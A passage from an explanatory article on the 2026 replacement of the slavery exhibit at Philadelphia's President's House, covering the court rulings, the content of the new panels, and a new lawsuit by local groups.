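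Hardiman added that the city's reading of the 1948 law would give the owners of a single private hall a veto over the entire 55-acre park. This objection is fair, because a local body with a veto could block an honest correction as easily as a political one.

The one remaining obstacle was a court order in a separate case that had temporarily stopped the Park Service from changing content at its sites across the country, according to WHYY's *Court ruling clears way to replace slavery exhibit in Philadelphia*. An appeals court in Boston removed that obstacle in early July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The last legal obstacle for the Trump administration’s own President’s House panels* (2026). Workers installed the new panels overnight on 14 July. Mayor Cherelle Parker said that doing it "under the cover of darkness" showed the government knew the action was shameful.

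#### What visitors see now

The new exhibits at the President's House in Philadelphia describe the nine enslaved people and their work, and call slavery "an odious and pernicious affront" to liberty. 6abc's *Third Circuit denies rehearing in Philadelphia's fight over President's House slavery exhibit* (2026) wrongly says they do not refer to slavery. But WHYY's *National Park Service replaces Philly's President's House slavery exhibit* (2026) reports that they give much more space to the mansion and the early presidency. "Celebrating Independence Throughout the Years" has replaced a panel called "The Dirty Business of Slavery". The Park Service has also dropped a map of slave-trade routes and a timeline of slavery, and the new text dwells on Washington's discomfort with slavery.

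Peggy Compton, a volunteer who reads the removed panels aloud to visitors, told 6abc that nothing on the new ones is historically inaccurate. She objects that they mute the tension between slavery and freedom at the country's founding. The case is harder to classify than the false report on Katyn, because the government removed accurate material for a political reason but does not seem to have replaced it with false claims.

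A change of emphasis could still affect what visitors believe. Students in Santiago trusted the church more after seeing a large display about its good works, and visitors to Philadelphia may similarly come away with a kinder view of Washington. Nobody appears to have surveyed visitors before and after the change. The evidence survives, as it did for many of the federal web pages that officials removed in 2025, because historians' research on the house does not depend on the panels. The main loss is that fewer people are likely to see it. Someone who came to see the Liberty Bell could learn about Oney Judge's escape in detail without having planned to, and is less likely to find the same material in a library.

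#### The position now

On 3 September the appeals court refused to rehear the case, but the city could still petition the Supreme Court. One of the city's original claims, that the Park Service broke its agreements with Philadelphia, was still pending.

On 23 November two local groups filed a new lawsuit. The Avenging the Ancestors Coalition had campaigned for years for the memorial, and The Black Journey runs walking tours of the city's Black history. They accuse the government of unconstitutional racial discrimination, a claim the city had not made, according to WHYY's *Philly activists sue anew over President’s House Site slavery exhibit* (2026). They can make this claim without owning the panels.

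If they win, restoring the exhibition should be easy. The park's superintendent told the court that the Park Service has the designs for everything it removed and could make replacements in three weeks for about $20,000.
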